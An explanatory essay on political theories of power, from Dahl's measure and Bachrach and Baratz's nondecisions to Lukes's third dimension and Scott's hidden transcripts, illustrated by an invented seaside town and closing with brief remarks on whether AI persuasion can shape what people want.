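# Power over what people want: Lukes's third dimension, real interests and AI persuasion

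## Three views of power, and the difference between persuasion and manipulation

Scholars have argued since the 1950s about how to identify power over other people. Some study open disputes and record who wins. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes replied that the most effective power prevents disputes by shaping what people want, so that they never object to what harms them. This is the third dimension of power, and later writers have looked for it in propaganda, schooling, the press, advertising and conversational AI systems.

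The claim is hard to prove. When nobody objects, an observer who says power is at work has to show what people would have wanted without it, or what is good for them whether they want it or not. People still dispute whether anyone can know either. The simpler views that Lukes was trying to improve on help explain this dispute.

### From open decisions to formed wants

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl started from the everyday intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on an American street corner who commands passing drivers to keep right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs traffic down a side street has some power over the drivers, because they would not otherwise have turned. What people would have done without the influence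 is the baseline. Every claim that an influence changed people's opinions or formed their wants depends on a baseline, even if the claim doesn't state it.

Dahl turned the comparison into arithmetic. Let p1 be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, which he labelled M, is the difference:

M = p1 − p2

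Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. When his teacher threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the teacher's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero. M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a father whose every request to mow the lawn sends his son off swimming. The calculation does not include what A intends.

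This definition is very broad. As Baumann and Cramer (2017) point out in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, if A asks B the time and B answers, A has got B to say something B would not otherwise have said, but it seems wrong to call that power. They reserve "power over" for the ability to secure the cooperation of people who start out unwilling.

Dahl studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results as *Who Governs?* (1961). According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, an article on the book, he used interviews and public records to identify everyone who took part in decisions between 1955 and 1959 in three areas: party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education. He judged influence by who successfully initiated proposals. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the most influential people differed from one area to the next, and Dahl drew the "pluralist"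 conclusion that no single elite ran the city. He did not claim that its citizens were equals. As G. William Domhoff, a critic of the study, summarises it, the mayor and his aides started the new programmes, while downtown businesses seldom initiated anything but could often block what they disliked.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a researcher who tracks proposals misses those that someone kept from being made. Dahl himself described New Haven's mayor as skilled at estimating what one local commission would support or reject, yet he took the commission's lack of vetoes as evidence that it was almost powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose.

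Bachrach and Baratz called this control over the agenda "nondecision-making". In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they wrote that it happens when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force keep grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. Their example comes from a study of "Springdale", a small rural town. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values, that few of those leaders were professionals, and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. A patient interviewer could still find these grievances.

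Lukes asked about the case in which an interviewer would find no conflict. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Stone, 2009) notes that Dahl himself thought all the major groups in New Haven shared a "prevailing system of beliefs". Dahl had also allowed that an elite might produce a "false consensus" through its hold over ideas, though he insisted that only a study of actual decisions could confirm it. Lukes thought this kind of agreement needed investigating. In passages that *Lukes on power* (2010) reproduces, he argued that power may prevent conflict from arising at all, and leave only a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of people who may not be conscious of having them. A person's real interests are what is good for them, or what they would want under better conditions, such as full information. These interests can differ from a stated preference, which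 is what the person reports wanting when asked.

Baldwin holds that Dahl's 1957 definition covered all this from the start, and that the long quarrel was mostly about how to measure power. Lukes concedes that the definition is wide enough but complains that it is too wide to guide research. Baldwin is right about the logic, since we can replace "B does the thing" with "B wants the policy" in M = p1 − p2. But the formula is hard to apply when a whole population has grown up under an influence, because nobody has observed p2, the probability that B would want the policy without that influence.

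### One beach, three views

In the invented seaside town of Saltmere, the only big employer is a hotel company that wants to fence off the public beach for its guests.

Suppose residents pack a council meeting to object, the company's director hints that the hotel may close for the winter, and the council votes five to two for the fence. On all three views the company has exercised power, because two sides had open preferences and one of them won. Dahl would compare the chance of a yes vote with and without the hint. If it was 70% with the hint and 20% without it, M, the difference, is 0.5.

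Now suppose there is no vote. Residents complain about the planned fence at home and in the pub, but the council hears objections only from people who pay for a surveyor's report, and half the town works for the hotel. Nobody files an objection. A researcher who read only the council's minutes would find no conflict, so Bachrach and Baratz would also look for complaints that residents made elsewhere, such as in the pub.

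In a third version nobody complains, even at home. For twenty years the company has paid for the local newspaper and the school's summer programme, and the editors and teachers have described the beach as dirty, dangerous and bad for house prices. Most residents tell a pollster that they are glad of the fence, so there is no contested vote or hidden grievance to study. Lukes would still see power here, provided that the company's money helped to produce the preference and that access to the beach is in the residents' real interests. Neither is easy to show. The residents might have preferred quiet and steady wages anyway, and someone who both swims and cleans rooms at the hotel has an interest in using the beach and also in keeping the fence.

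### Persuasion and manipulation

The company could instead have opened its accounts, shown that the hotel loses money without a private beach, and answered questions in the town hall until some residents changed their minds. That would have been persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or getting around their judgment.

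Dahl's formula gives a positive M in both cases. Baumann and Cramer think this groups together things that differ in kind. Recognizing a good argument takes abilities at least as sophisticated as making one, so if A rationally persuades B, both have exercised a power, but neither has exercised power over the other.

The boundary is harder to draw than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its revision of March 2026, sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would bypass reason completely. But a theorist who took that as the standard would have to acquit the guilt trip, the exaggerated sales pitch and the threat to sulk, since none of these switches off the victim's reasoning. Daniel Susser,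 Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose instead that manipulation is hidden influence, of which the target is not aware and could not easily become aware. Misdirection and gaslighting fit well. Nagging and peer pressure do not, because it is rather difficult not to notice them. Bachrach and Baratz took a similar line in 1963: the manipulator disguises the demand, and a successful one leaves the other party unaware that there was a demand at all. (They filed manipulation under force and not under power, on the ground that the victim never gets to choose. Lukes's third dimension takes in much of what they had set aside.)

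People can also manipulate others with true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of such framing answer that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, having to choose some stories does not excuse a Saltmere editor who prints nothing false but picks the ones about broken glass in the sand week after week.

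Researchers who study AI often use "persuasion" more loosely. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it or the system offered reasons. A chatbot that is "persuasive" in this sense may have argued well, invented statistics or flattered people into agreement, and we would have to read the conversations to find out which.

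### Beliefs, choices and wants

Influence can also act on either a person's preferences or their goals. Baumann and Cramer distinguish preferences, which are fairly stable rankings of what is desirable, from goals, which depend on those preferences and on what the person takes the circumstances to be. Someone who prefers a walk when it is sunny and a book when it rains will change plans with the weather, but their preferences stay the same. Threats and offers likewise change goals without changing preferences. A robber's victim hands over the wallet because he prefers life without a wallet to the risk of losing both, and he already had that preference before the robbery.

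In Saltmere, the company could change a resident's beliefs by convincing her that the beach is polluted. She would still love swimming, but would think that swimming there would make her ill. The company could instead change her choice by offering free use of the hotel pool to every household that doesn't object. She would accept the offer, though her beliefs and her desire for the beach would stay the same. Or it could change what she wants, so that after some years the sea no longer appeals to her, even if it is clean and she has no pool to use. Any process that changes what someone wants in this way is preference shaping, whether or not anyone intends it.

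One way to tell whether the company changed a belief, a choice or a want is to undo its influence. If she opposes the fence again after a clean water test, the company had changed a belief. If she objects as soon as the free pool ends, it had changed a choice. If neither makes any difference, a changed want becomes the more likely explanation. This method is only rough, because people want many things as a means to other things, and those wants change when their beliefs do.

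Most persuasion experiments don't test whether a message changes what people want. *Artificial Influence* draws on 1953 work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who distinguished opinions from attitudes. An opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a specific question, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid something. Experimenters typically measure opinions, by asking people how far they agree with a statement about some policy, either before and after a message or only after it. One new fact may move a person ten points on such a question without changing what she wants, and she may move back within days. Hovland's group warned that people can appear to have changed their minds without any lasting change in behaviour.

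### How to read an effect

Dahl's M is a difference between two probabilities, and experimenters report the same kind of difference in percentage points. They randomly choose who gets a message, and the group that doesn't get it is the baseline. If 40% of that group support the fence and 46% of the other group do, the effect is 6 percentage points. This is also a 15% relative increase, which sounds larger. The effect depends on the baseline as well as the message, so a chatbot will usually look stronger when compared with no message than with a good leaflet.

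When people answer on a scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers often divide the shift in their answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. A shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, and 0.5 if it is 10. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the baseline group to about its 58th percentile. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it can make a message look more persuasive than it was, because a small shift counts as many standard deviations when people's answers were close together to begin with.

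The setting of an experiment can also affect the size of the effect it finds. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually pay them, show them the message and ask their opinion, often within minutes. In a field experiment, the message reaches people in ordinary life, where they can ignore it, and researchers often record actions such as voting or donating. Suppose a leaflet moves its readers by 10 points, but only one household in ten reads it. A survey experiment in which everyone reads it will show an effect of 10 points, while a field experiment that counts every household will show an effect of 1 point.

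There is also no single scale for ranking influences. Dahl compared his own power to get nearly all of ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with the power of the New Haven police to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought that any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. It is equally hard to compare an AI system that shifts millions of people by one point with a preacher who converts a dozen. The long-run shaping that interests Lukes may also leave no comparison group, as in Saltmere, where everybody has been reading the newspaper for twenty years.

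### What divides the positions

Do the residents of Saltmere have real interests that differ from what they tell the pollster, and who is entitled to say what those interests are? Are the residents really convinced, or are they only keeping up appearances, as the political scientist James Scott found slaves, serfs and peasants doing? Can a newspaper and a school shape what people want, and not only what they believe or dare to say, and can a state or an AI system do it better?

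Theorists also disagree about whether power requires intention. Dahl's measure leaves intention out, but Baldwin thinks the word "get" in Dahl's definition implies a purpose. *Two Faces of Power* allows that people may dominate a town without being conscious of it. If nobody at the hotel company meant to change how the town felt about the sea, did the company exercise power over the town? And how could a resident who dislikes the beach tell whether the dislike is her own?

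## Lukes's case: power that forms people's wants

Lukes set out his view in a short book, *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprinted it almost unchanged and added two chapters, correcting some of it and defending the rest. The 1974 argument begins with the fact that people constantly affect one another, mostly in ways that nobody would call power. Anyone who studies power therefore has to decide which effects matter. Lukes decided that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests.

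This excludes harmless effects, such as getting someone to tell you the time, and cooperation towards a shared goal. The sociologist Talcott Parsons and the philosopher Hannah Arendt had both used "power" for something close to such cooperation. Parsons meant the authority to make binding decisions on behalf of a group, and Arendt meant people's ability to act together. Lukes replied that their definitions hide what most students of power want to understand, which is how some people get others to comply by overcoming or preventing their opposition. He used the word "influence" for cases where no interests conflict.

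Much therefore depends on what interests are. Dahl and his followers identified them with the policies people openly support. Bachrach and Baratz added wants that people conceal or cannot get a hearing for. Lukes argued that people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, in which case their interests lie in what they would want if they were able to choose. He admitted that this makes any claim about power partly a moral judgment, because saying that a policy is in your interest already gives a reason for it. He thought the same was true of the other two views.

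A ruler could exploit this by claiming to know what his subjects really want. To guard against that, Lukes held that B, not A, identifies B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy", free from A's power. His example of such conditions was democratic participation. Critics have asked how anyone would recognize these conditions, and whether there is any fact about B's real interests for the choice to reveal.

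### What silence can hide

Bachrach and Baratz had conceded that a researcher who finds no grievances, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. They added that telling genuine agreement from enforced agreement was perhaps a job for a philosopher. Lukes thought this presumption ruled out manipulated agreement by definition. People may accept their position because they cannot imagine another, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it, and they would not complain to an interviewer in any of these cases.

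In 2005 Lukes borrowed an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. The widows were considerably worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Anyone who measured harm by complaints would have concluded that the men needed help and the women were fine. The survey covers how people describe their condition rather than what they want, but it shows that a lack of complaints can be a very misleading sign of how people are doing.

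Dahl, who had allowed for a "false consensus", also wrote in *Who Governs?* that schools had indoctrinated almost every adult to some degree. Lukes complained that Dahl's method made no use of this observation.

This shows only that silence can hide an imposed agreement. To claim that it does so in a given town, Lukes said, a researcher has to support a counterfactual and a mechanism. The counterfactual, which serves as the baseline, is that B would have thought, wanted or done something different without A's action or inaction. The mechanism is the means by which A prevented this. In an open conflict, the researcher already has the counterfactual because the losers have said what they wanted. When the residents of Saltmere say they like the fence, the researcher needs indirect evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

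This is harder when two influences act at once. Suppose the Saltmere newspaper and the school would each have turned everyone against the beach on their own. Taking away either one changes nothing, so Dahl's M is 1 − 1 = 0 for each, although between them they turned the whole town. Lukes said that in a case like this both influences exercise power in an "operative" sense, because each is sufficient, but neither does so in the "effective" sense of making a difference. He left open how a researcher could identify such cases. This is a large gap, because most people grow up under several influences that push the same way.

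### Can anyone study what did not happen?

The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought the project was hopeless. For every event there are infinitely many others that did not occur, so a researcher has to choose which of these "non-events" to explain. If the researcher chooses outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, Dahl's method in New Haven had a reasonable chance of finding them. But choosing outcomes that an outsider thinks the residents should have wanted decides the result in advance. Polsby also saw that a researcher who can assign "real" interests to a class can dismiss any member who disagrees as a victim of false consciousness, and then no evidence could count against the theory.

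Raymond Wolfinger, another defender of Dahl's approach, made the point more exactly. Suppose a theory predicts that people in a certain position will protest if left to themselves, but they don't. Someone may have exercised power over them, or the theory may have been wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Lukes answered that both men had drawn a conclusion about the world from a difficulty of method. Power may have been at work even if nobody can show that it was. That is correct, but it is of little use to a researcher, because the same defence can be made of any claim of hidden power, including a false one. His better answer was that a failure to act can have consequences that a researcher can specify and check. Something that doesn't happen in one town may happen among similar people in the next, and then the choice of what to explain no longer depends on the outsider's taste.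 His example was a study of smoke.

### Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why air pollution became a political issue much later in some American cities than in others. According to Lukes, he first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population fully explained the difference. He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

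Crenson's explanation was that Gary had a single dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city, and a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its law, no strong party. For years US Steel did not have to fight a pollution law in Gary, because people expected it to object and kept the question off the agenda. When activists did press the company, its executives agreed that the smoke was terrible and then did nothing. One activist later said that a fight might have accomplished something. The issue finally came up largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, Crenson argued, US Steel influenced the law's content without acting.

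Two cities can differ in many ways, so Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also tended to keep pollution off the agenda, since clean air benefits everyone and gives a party few favours to hand out. But where industry seemed powerful, a strong party had a reason to raise the issue, because it could trade with industry for influence. Crenson also found that issues crowd one another out, and cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore air pollution.

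Lukes calls Crenson's hypotheses highly plausible but only weakly supported by the statistics. He reports in a note that the highest of Crenson's correlations was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so most of these account for between 4% and 16%. Lukes also mentions a rival explanation, that some forms of city government are bad at handling air pollution.

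The study works as a reply to Polsby because it identifies something that didn't happen in Gary, shows that it happened in the city next door, and proposes a mechanism. Lukes thought the counterfactual hardly needed defending, since people would rather not be poisoned. But he added the condition that they would not lose their jobs as a result of cleaner air, which is a lot to assume in a city with one big employer. A steelworker who put up with smoke to keep his wages may have understood his interests well. Lukes returned to the problem in 2005 and suggested that the workers' real interest was to have both clean air and work, which would require controls throughout the United States so that no city lost out by acting first.

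Crenson's study of Gary is good evidence of control over the agenda through reputation, but weak evidence that power formed people's wants. Lukes placed the study on the borderline between the second view and his own. Crenson wrote that local institutions can control what people choose to care about, and that they can keep a diffuse discontent from becoming a demand. But people with a diffuse discontent still dislike the smoke, and some activists in Gary openly said they did. Crenson's interviews with leaders in the 51 cities could not show whether ordinary residents had stopped minding it.

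### The Clear Fork Valley

Lukes also recommended John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) as a fine example of the deeper analysis he had in mind. The book is about coal miners and their families in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a company based in London owned most of the land. Gaventa wanted to know why people who lived with such obvious inequality so seldom challenged it.

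He used all three views. Families depended on the coal and land companies for jobs and often for housing, so they could lose both by complaining. Questions that would have embarrassed the landowner, such as how little tax it paid, rarely reached local politics. Gaventa also argued that people who repeatedly lose open conflicts stop expecting to win. After enough defeats they may stop trying, and eventually they may accept the winners' explanation of why things are as they are. In his view, defeats in open conflict (the first dimension) and exclusion from the agenda (the second) help to produce the third, a mechanism that Lukes had mostly left unexplained in 1974.

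Gaventa's case is better than Gary, and even James Scott, the leading sceptic about formed wants, has partly accepted it. Scott argues that subordinate people usually comply without being convinced, but he conceded that Gaventa's book supports the idea that people can come to believe in their own subordination, or at least to think it inevitable. Believing in subordination is quite different from thinking it inevitable, though. A miner who comes to think that nobody can beat the company has changed his estimate of his chances, but he may still want the land as much as his grandfather did. Miners in the area went on strike in the early 1930s, and a family that remembered how that ended had reason to keep quiet.

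The sociologist Charles Tilly listed reasons why subordinate people comply, and Lukes quotes the list with approval. His reasons include getting something in return, having too much to lose by resisting, being held in place by force and inertia, and remaining unaware of their true interests. Lukes accepts that all of these can operate together, and claims only unawareness for his third dimension. To show that power has formed people's wants, a researcher therefore has to show that wages, fear and habit do not already explain their silence. In Gary and the Clear Fork Valley, they explain a lot of it. The valley gives better evidence of lowered expectations than of altered wants.

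### When power slackens

Lukes suggested a more general test of whether people really agree, which is to watch what they do when the pressure on them weakens. He took the idea from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, who observed that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke its continuous contact with the faithful. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted when their regime relaxed its control in 1968.

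He also looked at the Indian caste system, which many outsiders have taken for real agreement on unequal values. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that lower castes often rose within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, although the system in theory forbade this. Large numbers of people classed as untouchable converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality. In 1956 many followed their leader B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism. Lukes concluded that the lower castes' acceptance of their status had resulted from power.

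This evidence is weak support for Lukes, because people who leave as soon as they can probably wanted to leave all along. If so, they had complied out of fear or a lack of options, and the power over them belongs to the first two dimensions. The faster they change, the weaker the evidence that power formed their wants. Lukes needs cases of people who sincerely accepted their position and came to judge it differently after someone removed the influence that had taught them to accept it.

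His 2005 chapters come closer to this. He quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose members soon stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. The women's own judgment seems to have changed. Lukes adds that the example is convincing only if no third party was putting pressure on them. Such pressure is hard to rule out, since a women's group is itself an influence.

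To explain how power could form a want, Lukes went back to John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill argued that men wanted their wives to be willing, not merely obedient, so they used the whole of women's education to teach submission. A wife also depended on her husband for nearly every privilege and pleasure, which made pleasing men the main object of a girl's upbringing. Mill also noted that more and more women saw through this, which fits Lukes's later view that such power is at most partly effective.

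The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that in cases like these, people often talk themselves out of wanting what they cannot have without being made to, as the fox in the fable decided that the grapes were sour. Their resignation may suit the rulers, but that does not show that the rulers caused it. Lukes agreed that a claim of manipulation needs evidence, but denied that power has to be deliberate, and he saw no reason why rulers could not encourage resignation. The burden of proof therefore stays with whoever claims to have found the mechanism, as in his 1974 test.

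### What Lukes changed in 2005

Lukes called his old definition of power a mistake because it described only the exercise of power, whereas power is a capacity, which someone may have and never use. A judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, whatever sentences they pass. Power also differs from the resources behind it. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam but did not get its way. The story of US Steel fits this view well, since a company that gets what it wants because others anticipate its reaction has, if anything, more power than one that has to campaign.

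The old definition also treated all power over others as harmful. Lukes now accepted that power can serve the people subject to it, as in seat-belt laws, teaching, parenting and conducting an orchestra. He described power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or affecting other people's for better or worse. He now treated domination as only one kind of power, the ability to constrain people's choices, by coercion or by securing their compliance, in a way that impedes them from living as "their own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza.

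In Saltmere, a swimming teacher who gives a frightened child a love of the sea has formed a want, and so has a newspaper editor who teaches the same child to find the sea disgusting. By the 1974 definition, the teacher exercised no power because she did the child no harm. By the 2005 account, both exercised power, though neither necessarily dominated the child. Proving that an influence formed a want therefore does not establish domination. A researcher must also argue that the influence worked against the person's interests.

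Lukes made that argument harder for himself by admitting that interests are many and often conflict. In 1974 he had written as if each person or group had a single set of interests. In 2005 he denied that there is a definitive list of real interests. He said that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and has to be justified case by case. He kept the phrase "false consciousness" but used it to mean the result of a power to mislead people by censoring information, spreading disinformation or making something seem natural when it could be different. This is more modest than the Marxist version, in which a party or a theorist already knows where history is going. It is also easier to investigate, because a researcher can often check whether someone misled people without first deciding what is good for them.

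Lukes kept the link between power and responsibility. On his account, people exercise power only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what their actions would do. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without testing it exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Where nobody could have acted otherwise, Lukes speaks of structure rather than power. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward disputes this distinction.

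### The preface of 2025

A third edition followed in 2021, and in 2025 Lukes wrote a preface for a republication of the book, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published. He still holds that power belongs to agents, whether individuals or groups, and that it can exist without anyone deliberately exercising it. He puts more emphasis than before on how the dimensions affect one another. Censorship may first make people watch what they say, and they may later come to believe in the limits they have been obeying. Shared symbols and rituals can instead prepare people for open resistance.

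Most of the preface's political examples come from Donald Trump's second administration. Lukes argues that much of its support is third-dimensional, meaning that voters give it willingly, through processes they don't notice or don't mind, and against many of their own interests, such as social security and public health. He describes a mechanism, political rhetoric no longer constrained by facts, but doesn't give the counterfactual he demanded in 1974. Some of these voters may know what they stand to lose and care more about something else, and by his own account of conflicting interests that would not make them dupes.

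Lukes says little about AI because he thinks it is too early for confident claims about its effect on power, except that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over those without it. In the Circus Bazaar preface, however, he says that an AI system cannot itself hold power, because we attribute power to those we can hold responsible, and not to machines or algorithms. He relies on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that the models reorganize what humans have produced, but have no conception of truth and do not form goals and act on them. Lukes adds that the models cannot stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary.

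This conclusion depends on a disputed description of AI systems. If a system did form its own goals and judgments, his reason for excluding it would no longer apply. The conclusion also doesn't extend to the systems' owners, just as the owners of printing presses have often had a great deal of power although the presses have none. If a chatbot changes what its users want, Lukes's account directs attention to the company that trained it. His drug company example suggests asking whether the company could have found out what its product was doing to people, and whether it could have built the product differently.

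## Scott's case: people comply without being convinced

Fear and repeated defeat explain much of the silence in the Clear Fork Valley, and James Scott thought they explain most of the silence of subordinate people anywhere. In his view, outsiders who conclude that peasants or slaves are content with their position have usually heard only what those people say when the powerful might be listening.

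### The machines in Sedaka

Scott's best evidence comes from the fourteen months he spent between 1978 and 1980 in a rice-growing village of about seventy households in Kedah, north-western Malaysia. *Weapons of the Weak* (Scott 1985) calls the village Sedaka, a pseudonym. Irrigation had given it two rice crops a year since 1972, and at first almost everyone gained. Poor families had two harvests to cut and thresh, and could bargain for higher wages at the busiest times.

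Combine harvesters appeared in 1976. By the irrigated season of 1979 they were cutting 60% of the village's rice land, and a year later more than 80%. More than two-thirds of the families had earned money from field labour, and a quarter had got over half their income from it. Rosni, a widow with five children at home, and her eldest daughter earned 350 Malaysian dollars cutting rice in the main season of 1978. In the irrigated season of 1979 they earned 70. Women and children from at least fourteen families had also gathered the grain left on threshed stalks, and the machines almost ended this.

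Rich and poor agreed that the poor had lost, but they disagreed about who was to blame. The large farmers said they had no choice, because workers were scarce and the rice would spoil. Several added that the poor were too lazy to turn up. Scott found no evidence that a shortage of workers had caused serious crop damage in the years before the machines came.

When poor villagers argued with the larger farmers, they often stuck to the fairly safe subject of efficiency. Mat "halus", a landless labourer, told a tenant with a sizeable farm that the machine missed rows near the field banks and spilled grain when it turned. The tenant politely disagreed. Away from the farmers, the poor talked about character. Rokiah, who planted and cut rice for wages, said that the people who hired the machines had no compassion. Karim, who threshed, pointed out that a machine doesn't ask for its wages in advance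 or expect charity. Mat "halus" blamed his neighbours rather than the government, because the machines wouldn't have come if nobody had hired them. Hamzah, another labourer, had to flatter and defer to others to make a living, but he told Scott that people like him were being ruined.

The poor complained and also resisted, but they did not stop the harvesting machines. Danny Reviews' *Weapons of the Weak* mentions strikes against the machines, petty theft and the killing of animals. Scott grouped such acts with foot-dragging and feigned ignorance as everyday resistance, which needs little planning and avoids open confrontation.

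Scott used no tape recorder for these conversations, and much of the "private" talk is what people said to him, a foreign visitor. But he spent most of his last two months presenting his findings to the villagers, and he changed his analysis when they criticized it. Few researchers do this, and it reduces the chance that he imagined the villagers' resentment.

### Public and hidden transcripts

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott named the two kinds of talk he had heard. The public transcript is what subordinate and powerful people say and do in front of each other, and the hidden transcript is what subordinate people say and do out of the hearing of the powerful. The powerful also have a hidden transcript, such as the things landlords say among themselves but would not say to tenants. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) notes that this later book is less empirical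 than the village study. Scott took its examples from slavery, serfdom, caste and other systems with large differences in power.

Scott expected the two transcripts to differ most where speaking out is most dangerous. If he was right, unanimous praise for a cruel master is weaker evidence of belief than unanimous praise for a mild one. In the version of Saltmere where nobody complains, even at home, he would also have asked who was listening when the residents said they were glad of the fence, since half the town works for the hotel.

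Scott compared what people say under more pressure with what they say under less. He accepted that no conversation is free of pressure, even after the landlord has left. Pak Yah, a landless labourer, used to sit on his steps with other poor supporters of the opposition party, and they talked differently there than they would have in front of the ruling party's local leader. But these men relied on one another for favours, so each had reason to say what the others wanted to hear.

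### Believing it just and believing it inevitable

False consciousness is a mistaken view of one's own situation or interests that helps keep one subordinate. Scott distinguished a thick version, in which subordinate people believe the order that keeps them down is just, from a thin version, in which they believe only that it is inevitable, like the miner who decides that nobody can beat the company.

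Scott's case against the thick version starts from the point that people can obey for many reasons, such as those on Tilly's list. Near the end of *Weapons of the Weak*, he concluded that claiming the poor share the values of the rich requires evidence beyond obedience, from settings where the poor have least to fear.

He argued that where historians and anthropologists have such evidence, it mostly shows disagreement. Eugene Genovese found that American slaves had their own religious emphasis on liberation and their own justifications for theft and flight. Gerald Mullin, who studied slavery in Virginia, found that when certain slaves spoke to their masters while drunk, the masters invariably described them with words like "bold" and "impudent". There is some evidence that, when it is safe, untouchables in India reject much of what the caste system teaches about them. The sociologists Nicholas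 Abercrombie and Bryan Turner reached a similar conclusion about subordinate classes in a 1978 article, which *Ideology and Classes* summarizes.

Scott thought the thin version much more plausible, but he objected when other writers inferred the thick one from it. People cannot avoid bad weather, yet nobody concludes that they think it is just. Farmers curse it and perform rituals to change it. When the poor in Sedaka said that protesting about the harvesters was useless, they had already tried to stop them and failed. They were judging their chances correctly, which did not mean that they approved.

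Scott also tested whether the smallholders had stopped wanting what they could not get. They never brought up land reform, which no party or official had ever proposed to them. When Scott raised it, almost all of them were enthusiastic, and many suggested a limit on how much land a rich family needed. He compared them to French peasants in 1788, who were not yet discussing which châteaux to sack but probably already had the opinions about aristocrats that would lead them to do it.

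This is direct evidence against Lukes's reading of silence, because the villagers did not demand land reform but wanted it as soon as someone mentioned it. It is not conclusive, since a poor man has little reason to tell a visiting professor that he would refuse free land. The villagers' complaints about the machines are also ambiguous. Scott himself stressed that rich and poor in Sedaka argued about facts while appealing to the same values, such as generosity to neighbours. Someone who says that a rich farmer lacks compassion may still accept that some farmers should be rich. Scott thought that poor people appeal to the official values because the rich cannot easily reject claims based on them, but a person could do this and still accept the inequality.

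Scott allowed two exceptions. The first is an institution that isolates people from each other and watches them almost all the time. The sociologist Barrington Moore had argued that some prisoners in Nazi concentration camps came to accept the moral authority of their guards. Scott replied that this happened only after the camps had destroyed almost every trace of independent social life, and even then only to some prisoners. Slaves, serfs and wage labourers, by contrast, usually have somewhere to talk to each other. The second exception, which Scott added in 1990, is a system in which many subordinates can expect to hold power themselves one day. Young men who obey the village elders may sincerely support the elders' privileges because they expect to become elders themselves.

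### Why nobody knows what the neighbours think

The economist Timur Kuran reached a related conclusion about whole societies in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference in public that one does not hold in private. One person's opinion hardly ever changes what a government does, but that person can lose a job or friends by expressing it. Many people will therefore say what is safe, even if they dislike lying.

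Each of them then makes it harder for the next to speak. Kuran gave everyone a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person will join. Suppose ten people in Saltmere have these thresholds for opposing the fence, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person objects whatever the others do, so 10% are in opposition. Nobody else has a threshold of 10 or less, so no one joins. Now suppose a quarrel with the hotel lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins, which makes 20%. This is enough for the third person, who makes it 30%, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting. Only one person's threshold changed, and nobody, except perhaps her, dislikes the fence more than before. Kuran used this model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even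 the people who took part in them.

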